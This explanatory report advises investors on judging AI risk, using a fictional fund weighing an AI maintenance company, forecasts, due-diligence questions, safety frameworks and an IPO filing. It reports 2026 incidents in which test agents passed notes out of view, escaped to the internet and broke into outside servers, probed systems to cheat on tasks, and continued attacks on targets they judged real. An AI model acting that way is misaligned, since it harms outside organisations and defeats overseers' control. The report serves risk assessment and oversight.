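A better estimate matters when a safeguard is more expensive. Suppose that keeping every customer's agents separate would cost $60 million over ten years and halve the harm. It would save $80 million on average, for a net gain of $20 million. If the manager first learned that one factor was low, the average harm would be $80 million, and the safeguard would save only $40 million, which is less than it costs. If the factor was high, the average harm would be $240 million, and the safeguard would bring a net gain of $60 million. Learning the factor first therefore raises the average gain from $20 million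 to $30 million, because the manager can skip the safeguard when the factor is low.

That extra $10 million is the same for all three factors, so the manager should study whichever is easiest to learn about. Nobody can find out today how many customers the company will have in year ten, and bad repairs that spread are too rare to measure by testing. But the harm per customer depends largely on how long a hospital takes to recover. A hospital can measure that in a drill by switching off the agents and restoring a damaged copy of its systems. A $100,000 drill would be a bargain even if it answered only part of the question. The hospital should repeat the drill every year, since it may recover quickly today only because it still has its technicians.

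### How accurate past forecasts have been

Forecasts of technology several decades ahead have a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and reported that judges considered fewer than half of the predictions good and timely. But about 80% of those on computers and communications came true.

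Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of progress with predictions from AI researchers, company leaders, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and Todd's earlier writing.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
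| When AI would solve a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
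| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

Forecasters did better on wider economic effects. Most expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. For the maintenance company, this suggests that the agents may improve sooner than the manager expects while effects on hospitals take longer. But 18 months of unusually fast progress can't show how forecasts perform over ten years, and effects that build up slowly may not have appeared yet.

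### What forecasters expect now

Experts still disagree about how fast AI will improve. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues report, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes four outcomes as plausible. Progress could stall, with AI still needing close human support. It could slow, leaving AI as a useful assistant for tasks that take hours or days. It could continue, so that AI does many month-long professional tasks, or accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at thinking tasks. The paper assigns no probabilities to these outcomes and uses information only up to October 2025. AI has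 improved considerably since then, so progress can no longer stall at that level, though it could still stall at a higher level.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of a large panel about artificial general intelligence. The survey defined this as AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100. If so, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these figures give roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of frontier developers expect it within one to four years.

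In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which is where the maintenance company's agents would work.

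Experts thought that such an event, if it ever happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035, which puts the chance of one anywhere in the world by then at about 31%. The manager gave one small company a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, about a thirtieth of the worldwide figure. The two events are defined differently, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that 1% is too high unless the company becomes very large. The fund would make its $600 million only if that happened, so the manager should keep the 1% for that case and use a lower figure if the company stays small.

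The median expert estimated a 1% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put a similar question to four leading AI models in September. Their median answer was 6%, with a range of 1.5% to 7.5%. Agreement between models is weak evidence, because they may have learned from the same human writing.

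### Whether the estimates are too weak to use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics. Human extinction by AI has no comparable set of past events, and nobody has a similar theory of AI and society, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the estimates guesswork. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

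A good track record doesn't establish that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who knows every true probability and another who is identical but never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks undetected for a whole career. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that figures on past deaths from AI would be of little use for estimating the risk from future systems.

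Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns governments, which have to justify restricting people's freedom. A fund that attaches conditions to its own money restricts only those who choose to take it, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. But their doubts about the evidence also apply to the fund. The manager's 1% is a guess, and multiplying it by other numbers doesn't make it more reliable.

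In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that stating probabilities is still useful, partly because it lets others check who predicts AI progress well. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and so has an interest in the answer. Such checks also work much better for frequent events than for rare disasters.

A stronger reply is that a sponsor often needs only to rank its options. The $1 million of work should save outsiders more than it costs if the chance of the $10 billion disaster is above one in 5,000. Both 1% and 0.1% are above that threshold, so the manager doesn't need to know which is right. Comparing two designs can be even easier. If one limits a bad repair to a single customer and the other doesn't, the first is safer whatever the chance of a bad repair.

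The manager can't rank two consequences when their ranges overlap. If losing technicians would cost outsiders between $50 million and $150 million, the manager can't say whether that is worse than the spreading repair, which would cost $20 million to $540 million. Someone who thinks the chance of the disaster is one in a million would also reject the $1 million of work, and no data could prove them wrong.

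The sponsor can still watch for early signs of trouble, which are much easier to observe than the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects for a similar reason. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which events would trigger a new assessment, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own. The fund could choose signs more directly related to its deal. The thresholds below are only examples.

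| Step | Sign to watch | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of repairs that technicians change or reject | Below 1% for six months |
| Adoption | Customers running the same version of the agents | More than 50 |
| Reliance | Technicians who can repair each main system by hand | Fewer than two at any hospital |
| Effect | Time a hospital needs to recover in the yearly drill | Twice as long as in the first drill |
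| Response | Customers with a tested manual backup | Fewer than nine in ten |

Rejected repairs could fall because the repairs have improved or because technicians have stopped checking them, so the fund's engineer should plant a few harmless faults and see whether anyone notices. The manager should set the thresholds before investing, because once the agents sell well, both the fund and the company will have a financial reason to dismiss a bad sign.

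## The questions to ask the developer

Only the company knows how many repairs technicians reject or how many customers run the same version of its agents, so the fictional fund's manager needs its help to watch for early signs of trouble. Several organisations have published questions for investors to ask, but few of those questions concern severe harm or effects ten years away.

### What investors ask now

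Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) introduced a due diligence tool that the institute built with Reframe Venture and ImpactVC. PRI, a UN-supported network of investors, publishes a questionnaire for limited partners to put to venture fund managers. Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm that invests only in AI, has released a version of the framework it uses. In *Underwriting Responsible AI*, Morris and Rosenberg describe the framework as a guide for discussion, not a checklist. The OECD (2026) issued *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which includes a page of examples for investors. Calvello proposed five questions in an August 2026 column for Institutional Investor.

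| Source | Who would use it | Main subjects | Severe or distant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Liberty Institute and partners | Venture funds; questions vary with a company's sector and stage | Data, suppliers, governance, user trust, legal compliance | Covers long-term dependence on a supplier |
| PRI | Limited partners choosing a venture fund | The manager's policies, deal terms, monitoring and reports | No questions on AI; one on side effects of companies' products |
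| Morris and Rosenberg | Venture funds considering early-stage AI companies | Social and ethical impact, regulation, technical risk | Scores the size of each possible harm |
| OECD | Mainly multinational companies, including investors; less demanding for small ones | A six-step process for finding and reducing harm | Lists weapons and critical infrastructure as high-risk uses |
| Calvello in Institutional Investor | Asset owners questioning private equity firms | Controls, outside checks, power to halt, liability | Mostly severe harm from advanced AI |

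PRI first published its questionnaire in 2021, before the current boom, and updated its cross-references in 2023. Its most useful question for this purpose is whether a manager identifies or acts on the effects, including unintended ones, of companies' products as they grow.

The tool from Project Liberty Institute and its partners goes further on one long-run consequence by helping investors check whether a company could lose control of its data and models by depending on a single supplier. But the announcement doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and Reframe Venture advertised the accompanying introduction to AI as having "no superintelligence talk". That probably suits founders who sell ordinary business software, but it wouldn't be enough for AI agents used inside a power company.

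Radical's framework scores each threat for its likelihood and the size of its consequences. Such scores can understate a rare disaster. If an investor rates each from one to five and multiplies them, a very unlikely $10 billion disaster (1 × 5) and a nearly certain $1 million loss (5 × 1) both score 5. But if the disaster has a 1% chance, its expected cost is about 100 times as large.

The OECD's guidance is "risk-agnostic", meaning that each company identifies its own most serious risks. This should keep the guidance from going out of date, but a company that never thinks about lost skills could follow all six steps and miss them. The OECD's definition of severity is more helpful. It covers how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether they could restore what they lost. For example, a hospital could recover from a one-day computer outage much more easily than from having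 no technicians for ten years.

Calvello's questions come closest to what the manager needs, but they leave out what a product might do with a better model and what customers might lose by relying on it.

### What could go wrong

The twelve questions in the two tables below draw on these sources and fill some of the gaps. They start with plain facts about the product, because the other answers depend on them.

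A company may use AI in more places than its founders mention. Ventures Platform's *Building and Backing AI Startups Responsibly Across Africa* gives the example of a payments company with a machine-learning model that detects fraud, a support agent that uses generative AI, and staff who paste internal documents into public chatbots. An investor needs to know which of these systems can change something without a person's approval.

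The product may also become more dangerous when its model improves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) explains that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may still have a dangerous ability, which someone could later access with a cleverly worded prompt. A test for misuse can miss that ability, so a good test uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

A sponsor should ask separately about failures that nobody notices, because they can do more harm than obvious ones. A hospital might fix a crashed system within hours, but a repair that quietly deletes one appointment in a hundred could do damage for months. The loss of technicians' skills would be even more gradual, and no error log would record it.

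| Question | Strong answer | Evasive answer | Document to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where do you use AI, whose models are they, and what can they change without a person's approval? | A full list, including tools that staff use | "Our AI is proprietary" | System diagram and list of permissions |
| 2. What could the product do with a much more capable model? | Names a new danger and the safeguard the company would add first | "It would just get better" | Risk assessment for the next model |
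| 3. Who could misuse it, and what is the worst they could do? | Describes an attack that testers tried and how far they got | "Our terms of service forbid that" | Report from the people who attacked it |
| 4. If it failed and nobody noticed, how far could the damage spread? | Describes a real case, how long it lasted and what changed afterwards | "We've never had a serious failure" | Incident log and latest recovery drill |
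| 5. What might customers be unable to do without you in ten years? | Names the skills at risk and helps customers practise them | "They won't want to go back" | Plan for a customer that leaves |

### Who would notice, stop it and pay

A company that checks its own controls has a reason to pass them, so the manager should find out who else has checked them and what the company let them see. A certificate can show that the company has a process for managing risk, but not that its agents are safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing AI risk standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems, and that scientists have no stable consensus on how to manage the risks of general-purpose ones.

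AI can also do harm before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. According to METR, OpenAI's safety policy covers agents the company uses only internally if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. For a small company, the main danger might be a coding agent with the password to every customer's system.

Calvello suggests asking whether anyone has the authority to halt deployment and whether they have ever used it. A company that has never needed to halt deployment can still give a good answer if it has practised doing so. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop.

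A company also needs a rule for when an updated system requires new tests. In February 2026 Google released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its policy, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Model Republic, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, asked whether the company had published any. A spokesperson replied, in part, that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. That alone doesn't answer the question, because Google's promise depends on how well the system performs, not only on which model it uses.

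The manager should also ask who would pay for harm to outsiders, since the company's own assets might cover very little of it. The last question is which harm the founders worry about most and can't yet prevent. Founders who have looked for problems will usually have an answer.

| Question | Strong answer | Evasive answer | Document to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Which controls prevent these harms, and who outside the company has checked them? | Names the tester, what it could see and what it found wrong | "We follow best practice" | Full test report, including who paid for it |
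| 7. How do you supervise the AI you use yourselves? | Limits its access, records its actions and has someone review them | "Only our engineers use it" | List of internal agents and their access rights |
| 8. Who can halt the product, and have they ever done so? | Names a person and a deputy, with the date of a halt or drill | "We all take safety seriously" | Written authority and record of the last halt |
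| 9. What result would make you stop selling or developing it? | Gives a number, the test that measures it and the person who decides | "We'd stop if it became unsafe" | Stopping rule, with earlier versions |
| 10. When does an update need new safety tests? | Describes an update the company delayed or tested again | "It's basically the same model" | Test results from before the last update |
| 11. Who pays if the product harms people who aren't your customers? | States the insured amount, the main exclusions and what the company could pay itself | "Our contracts limit our liability" | Insurance policy and standard customer contract |
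| 12. Which harm worries you most that you can't yet prevent? | Describes a specific problem and what the company does in the meantime | "We're confident in our safeguards" | Risk register or board minutes from before the first meeting |

### What a large developer can produce

A frontier developer should be able to answer many of these questions from its frontier safety framework, which is its published policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models. In December 2025, METR compared twelve of these policies and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

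| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Protections against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new protections | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
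| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Under most of the policies, the developer describes an ability that would make severe harm more likely and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add protections before releasing it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help people with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development.

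The policies also differ on who makes the final decision on release. At OpenAI it is the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, after hearing from an advisory group. Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to its chief scientist, while Naver leaves it to the board or its risk committee. A sponsor of OpenAI could ask how often the chief executive has rejected the group's advice.

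A precise threshold can still be weak. xAI's policy accepts a model for release if it is dishonest less than half of the time on a test called MASK. Google DeepMind may accept its security as adequate if it matches that of comparable models, which would mean little if every developer's security were poor.

METR found that the policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Some also cover loss of control, manipulation or discrimination. But METR doesn't list job losses, loss of skills or concentration of power among the main risks in any of the twelve policies, so a sponsor has to ask about those separately, even when a developer has a detailed policy.

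Some of the policies have changed since METR's count. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions 3.0 to 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, starting in February 2026. Based on version 2.2, METR counted Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development, but version 3.0 dropped the company's promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

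A sponsor should ask for the current and previous versions of the developer's frontier AI framework, and the reason for each change. A large frontier developer should already have one, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires such companies to publish a framework and comply with it.

### What to expect of a small company

Many start-ups rely on another firm's model. UT Ventures recommends asking whether a company built its own model, adapted an existing one or sends requests to another firm's. If the maintenance company sends requests to a frontier developer's model, the manager shouldn't expect the company to test for itself whether the model gives help with biological weapons. But the founders should know what the developer's tests found, and how much notice they would get before the developer changed or withdrew the model.

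The OECD suggests concentrating due diligence on "control points", companies that many other businesses depend on, such as the largest model developers. If a model developer investigates its own risks properly, that gives some reassurance about the products that use its model. But its investigation can't cover everything a small company adds. The developer may have tested the model thoroughly without knowing that one customer lets it restart a power company's systems. The OECD also notes that two AI systems may each be harmless but become dangerous when they interact.

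Early-stage companies have little money or staff for this work, and the OECD accepts that they will do less than large ones. But it says the effort should also depend on how severe the harm could be. A 40-person company whose agents can change a power company's software should therefore do much more than one of the same size that writes advertisements.

For the maintenance company, a reasonable minimum would be a list of what the agents can change, an incident log, a page naming who can halt the agents, and a record of the last drill. METR has drafted an example framework for developers below the frontier, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The founders could start from it, but a short document that their engineers follow would be worth more than a long one copied from OpenAI.

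### Five answers from the maintenance company

Suppose the manager and an engineer meet the founders, and the manager asks what the agents could do with a much more capable model. The founders reply that the agents would repair more faults, and that the model's developer takes care of safety. This answer is weak because the model's developer doesn't decide which hospital systems the agents can change. When the engineer asks what else the founders would do with a better model, they say they hope to repair the same fault at every customer at once. That could save hospitals a lot of trouble, but it would also let one bad repair reach all of them.

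The founders gave a much better answer about unnoticed failures. In March a repair stopped one hospital from sending appointment reminders, and a clerk noticed only nine days later. The company now compares each system's output before and after a repair. Nine days is far too long, since agents making 10,000 repairs a month would make about 3,000 more in that time. But the founders described a real failure and what they changed, and their account matches the incident log.

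Any founder can halt the agents, though none ever has. The engineer asks how someone would halt them at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, and learns that the technician on duty would have to telephone a founder and that hospitals have no switch of their own. The company could probably fix this within weeks, so it is a better reason to attach a condition to the investment than to refuse it.

When the manager asks what would make the company stop, the founders say they would stop if the agents became unsafe. The manager asks for a more exact condition. A week later, the founders propose suspending all automatic repairs if the same bad repair damages systems at two customers. The rule is crude and would come too late for the first customer, but an outsider could tell whether the company had followed it.

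The founders are open about who would pay for harm to others. Their contracts limit the company's liability to one year's fees, and its insurance covers up to $20 million, which is 0.2% of the $10 billion disaster. This is a strong answer because the manager can check both figures, but the situation it describes is bad because most of the people harmed would probably get nothing.

The manager shouldn't let good answers offset bad ones. The founders' candour about the reminders doesn't make up for their plan to change every customer's systems at once. They seem honest but unprepared, and the manager could reasonably continue if they agree to repair one customer's systems at a time and give each hospital a switch before the fund pays. If they refuse, the manager shouldn't invest, despite their good answers on other subjects.

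### What a limited partner asks the fund manager

Limited partners rarely meet the founders. They tend to rely on fund managers' knowledge of AI but admit they can't evaluate the managers well enough, according to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*. Pandian and Dunbar, writing for PRI when it launched its questionnaire, suspected that most due diligence on venture funds' environmental and social practices was "light touch".

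Reframe Venture advises limited partners to start with simple questions, such as how a manager thinks about responsible AI. That question is a fine opener, but almost any manager can answer it well. PRI takes a better approach, suggesting that managers explain their process using one or two examples from a recent fund and say whether that process led them to abandon an investment or change the terms. Limited partners can use the same approach for AI.

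| What the manager asks a company | What the limited partner asks the manager | Document to request |
|---|---|---|
| What could the product do with a much more capable model? | Which of your companies would worry you most if its model improved? | Investment memo for that company |
| If it failed and nobody noticed, how far could the damage spread? | How would you learn of an AI failure, and how soon would you tell us? | Incident reports from the last three years |
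| Who can halt the product, and have they ever done so? | At which companies have you seen someone do it? | Notes from the drill |
| What result would make you stop? | Which deal did you refuse or change because of an AI risk? | Investment memo for that deal |
| Who pays for harm to others? | How much could the fund lose, and how much could our other holdings lose? | Summary of the companies' insurance |

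Radical Ventures has declined to invest in certain start-ups over AI safety risks, according to The Logic's *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool*. A manager who has made dozens of AI investments without refusing one or changing its terms over such risks may have been lucky, but more likely hasn't looked very hard for them.

The pension fund in the earlier example has already committed its $30 million to the fictional fund. It can still ask these questions, but it will have more influence when the manager wants money for the next fund. ImpactAlpha reports that about half of the venture investors in the survey described earlier expected responsible AI to come up in their next fundraising. The pension fund could also ask the manager for a side letter, a separate agreement giving it the right to hear about serious incidents.

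A popular manager might choose less demanding investors. Limited partners can reduce that risk by agreeing on a common list of questions, which would also save the manager from answering a different list from each investor. PRI advises investors to weigh the value of any extra question against the work it creates for the manager.

### Rehearsed answers

Founders can prepare once investors publish their questions, and an AI model can write a convincing safety policy in minutes. The organisations behind the questionnaires partly accept this criticism. PRI writes that a questionnaire "can never replace the dialogue between investor and manager", and Reframe Venture tells investors not to send its tool to founders as a form.

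Some evidence suggests that companies publish AI principles when investors ask for them. Since 2022 a coalition of investors has approached 44 of the 150 companies in a benchmark of digital businesses, mainly those without public AI principles. The OECD reports that this helped push 14 more companies to announce principles by 2023, for a total of 47. But interest in AI grew enormously in those years, so some of the companies would probably have published principles anyway. Publishing principles also doesn't show that a company made its products safer.

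Founders will find it harder to rehearse their answers if the manager requests records that should already exist. They can write a policy overnight, but a year of incident reports that match customers' complaints is much harder to invent. The manager can also ask different people the same question. If a founder says the technician on duty can halt the agents, the engineer should ask that technician to do it on a test system. A private call to a hospital may reveal failures that the founders left out.

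Records need checking too, because an empty incident log could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was looking. The engineer can compare the log with customers' requests for help. If the founders repeat their most important answers in the contract, a false answer can have legal consequences.

Investors can treat the questions as a formality too. If the manager has already decided to invest, even truthful answers will change nothing. Before the meeting, the manager should write down which answers would end the deal and which would add a condition to it. The manager should also be more lenient about a problem that founders admit than about one they hide. If the founders lose the investment because they admitted the nine-day failure, they probably won't mention it to the next fund.

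## Checking the answers against filings, ratings and audits

The maintenance company's incident log confirmed what its founders said about the nine-day failure. The manager of the fictional fund can't check most of their other answers as easily. One way to judge an answer is to ask how likely the company would be to give it if something were wrong.

Suppose the manager sees a 20% chance that the agents have a serious fault nobody has reported, and the founders say they know of none. If they would have found and admitted such a fault only one time in ten, their answer lowers the chance to about 18%. A clean report from an outside engineer who would find the fault seven times in ten lowers it to 7%. The general formula is

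p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

Here p is the chance of a fault before the check and d is the chance that the check would reveal it. The formula assumes that the check never reports a fault that isn't there.

The table lists the evidence open to a sponsor, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Who looks behind it | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's answer | Nobody | What the company is willing to say | Whether the person answering knows the truth |
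| Published safety policy or risk report | Usually only the company | What the company has promised, and its reasons | Whether staff keep the promises |
| Stock-market filing | The company's lawyers, accountants and banks | Risks to shareholders that the company admits under threat of lawsuits | How much harm other people might suffer |
| Outside rating | Raters, mostly using public documents | How one developer's promises compare with another's | What happens inside the company |
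| Outside test or review | Evaluators, with whatever access the company grants | How a model behaves in particular tests | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Third-party audit | Auditors with access to records, systems and staff | Whether the company's claims match its practice | What the next version will do |

A company writes its own filings, but a false one can cost it a lot of money. Raters have less to gain from a good result than the company does, but they may know very little about the company.

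### What OpenAI and Anthropic missed

The intrusions of July 2026 show that a company's own assurance can be unreliable even when nobody is lying. In May, OpenAI was training research models that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately began leaving each other notes in an internal software service. On 26 May, one of them used that service to reach the internet.

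An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security problem in early July didn't know how much it mattered. They closed one route, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had found new routes, and they later broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were involved.

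OpenAI was running the test to measure how well its models could exploit software, and it accidentally learned that they were willing to break rules. The test made the problem worse because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during training.

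Anthropic missed intrusions by its own models for about three months. After OpenAI's announcement, it searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It had found all six by the day after the search began. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

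Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That description fits the open internet connection better than it fits four of the six runs, in which an older model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real and the attack continued anyway. In a later simulation of one incident, Anthropic found that newer models took harmful actions less often, but still "at concerning rates".

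Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic in October 2025, said there was a very low risk that its models' own actions would contribute to a catastrophe. They published a review by METR alongside their report. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", partly because of the recent incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

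An investor reading public documents in June could not have known any of this. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its stock-market filing on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), before it knew about the April intrusions, so even a perfectly honest draft would have left them out. If an investor had asked OpenAI's leaders whether an agent had ever escaped a test, they might have sincerely said "no", but the people running the tests could have given a better answer.

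A sponsor should therefore ask those people when they last searched their records for unexpected behaviour, and what they searched for. Reading a few records at random would rarely be enough. With six bad runs in 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one. The maintenance company's engineers would need software that searches every log for actions outside a customer's permissions.

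### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. American rules require a company filing for a listing to describe the important risks of buying its shares and explain how each could affect the company or the shares. Investors who lose money can sue over false or misleading statements in the filing, so it deserves more weight than an interview. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the filing's accuracy or adequacy.

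The risk section of Anthropic's filing fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, so length is weak evidence of danger. A company's lawyers have good reason to include almost every risk, since omitting one can lead to a lawsuit and adding one has very little downside.

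The content is more unusual. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic acknowledges that people within the company share this concern. The table draws on Ortutay, Nolan and a September account of the draft, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

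| Subject | What Anthropic tells shareholders | What someone outside the deal might still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems could do harm at scale without human intervention | How likely does the company think that is? |
| Testing | Models are getting better at hiding their aims, so its ability to measure alignment may decline | When would it stop relying on the tests? |
| Incidents | A serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation | How soon would the victims hear about it? |
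| Insurance | The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe | Who would pay the rest? |
| Power | AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries | What if Anthropic is the one that gains the power? |
| Competition | It must keep releasing models, and the return on safety spending is unclear | Which safety work would it cut first? |

Anthropic describes most of these risks as threats to its business. For example, it warns that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business". The rules require this kind of disclosure, and Brian Mulberry, a market strategist whom Ortutay quotes, praises them for making companies state their risks clearly to potential investors. The document is not intended to serve people who are harmed but own no shares.

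Some long-run harm to outsiders could look like good news to shareholders. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means existing customers spend about nine times what they did a year earlier. An investor will see fast growth, but if some of those customers are hospitals that no longer train technicians, the figure also reflects how much harder it has become for them to leave.

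The filing is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic's chief executive says about slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who went through the filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic won't slow down alone. He also reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The essay and the filing don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. But a sponsor who had read only the essay might have expected Anthropic to be more willing to slow down.

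Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company, and also plays down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic does give at least one example of such a sacrifice. It delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Theft would also hurt Anthropic's business, so the delay is weaker evidence that it would make a similar sacrifice to protect outsiders.

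A week after the first version, Anthropic amended the filing to add that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy, defined as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, compares the two versions and also finds a new total of $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Commitments of that size would make it expensive for the company to slow down, regardless of what its chief executive believes.

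Despite the warnings, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed that day at just over $97. The price leaves out most of the harm a catastrophe would do, because shareholders' losses are limited and nobody expects to trade shares after the worst outcomes. A sponsor therefore can't conclude from it that the market judged catastrophe unlikely.

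### How outsiders score developers

Raters ask what a developer has promised to do for everyone, which is closer to what a concerned sponsor wants to know. The most detailed rating of frontier safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

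Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
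| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

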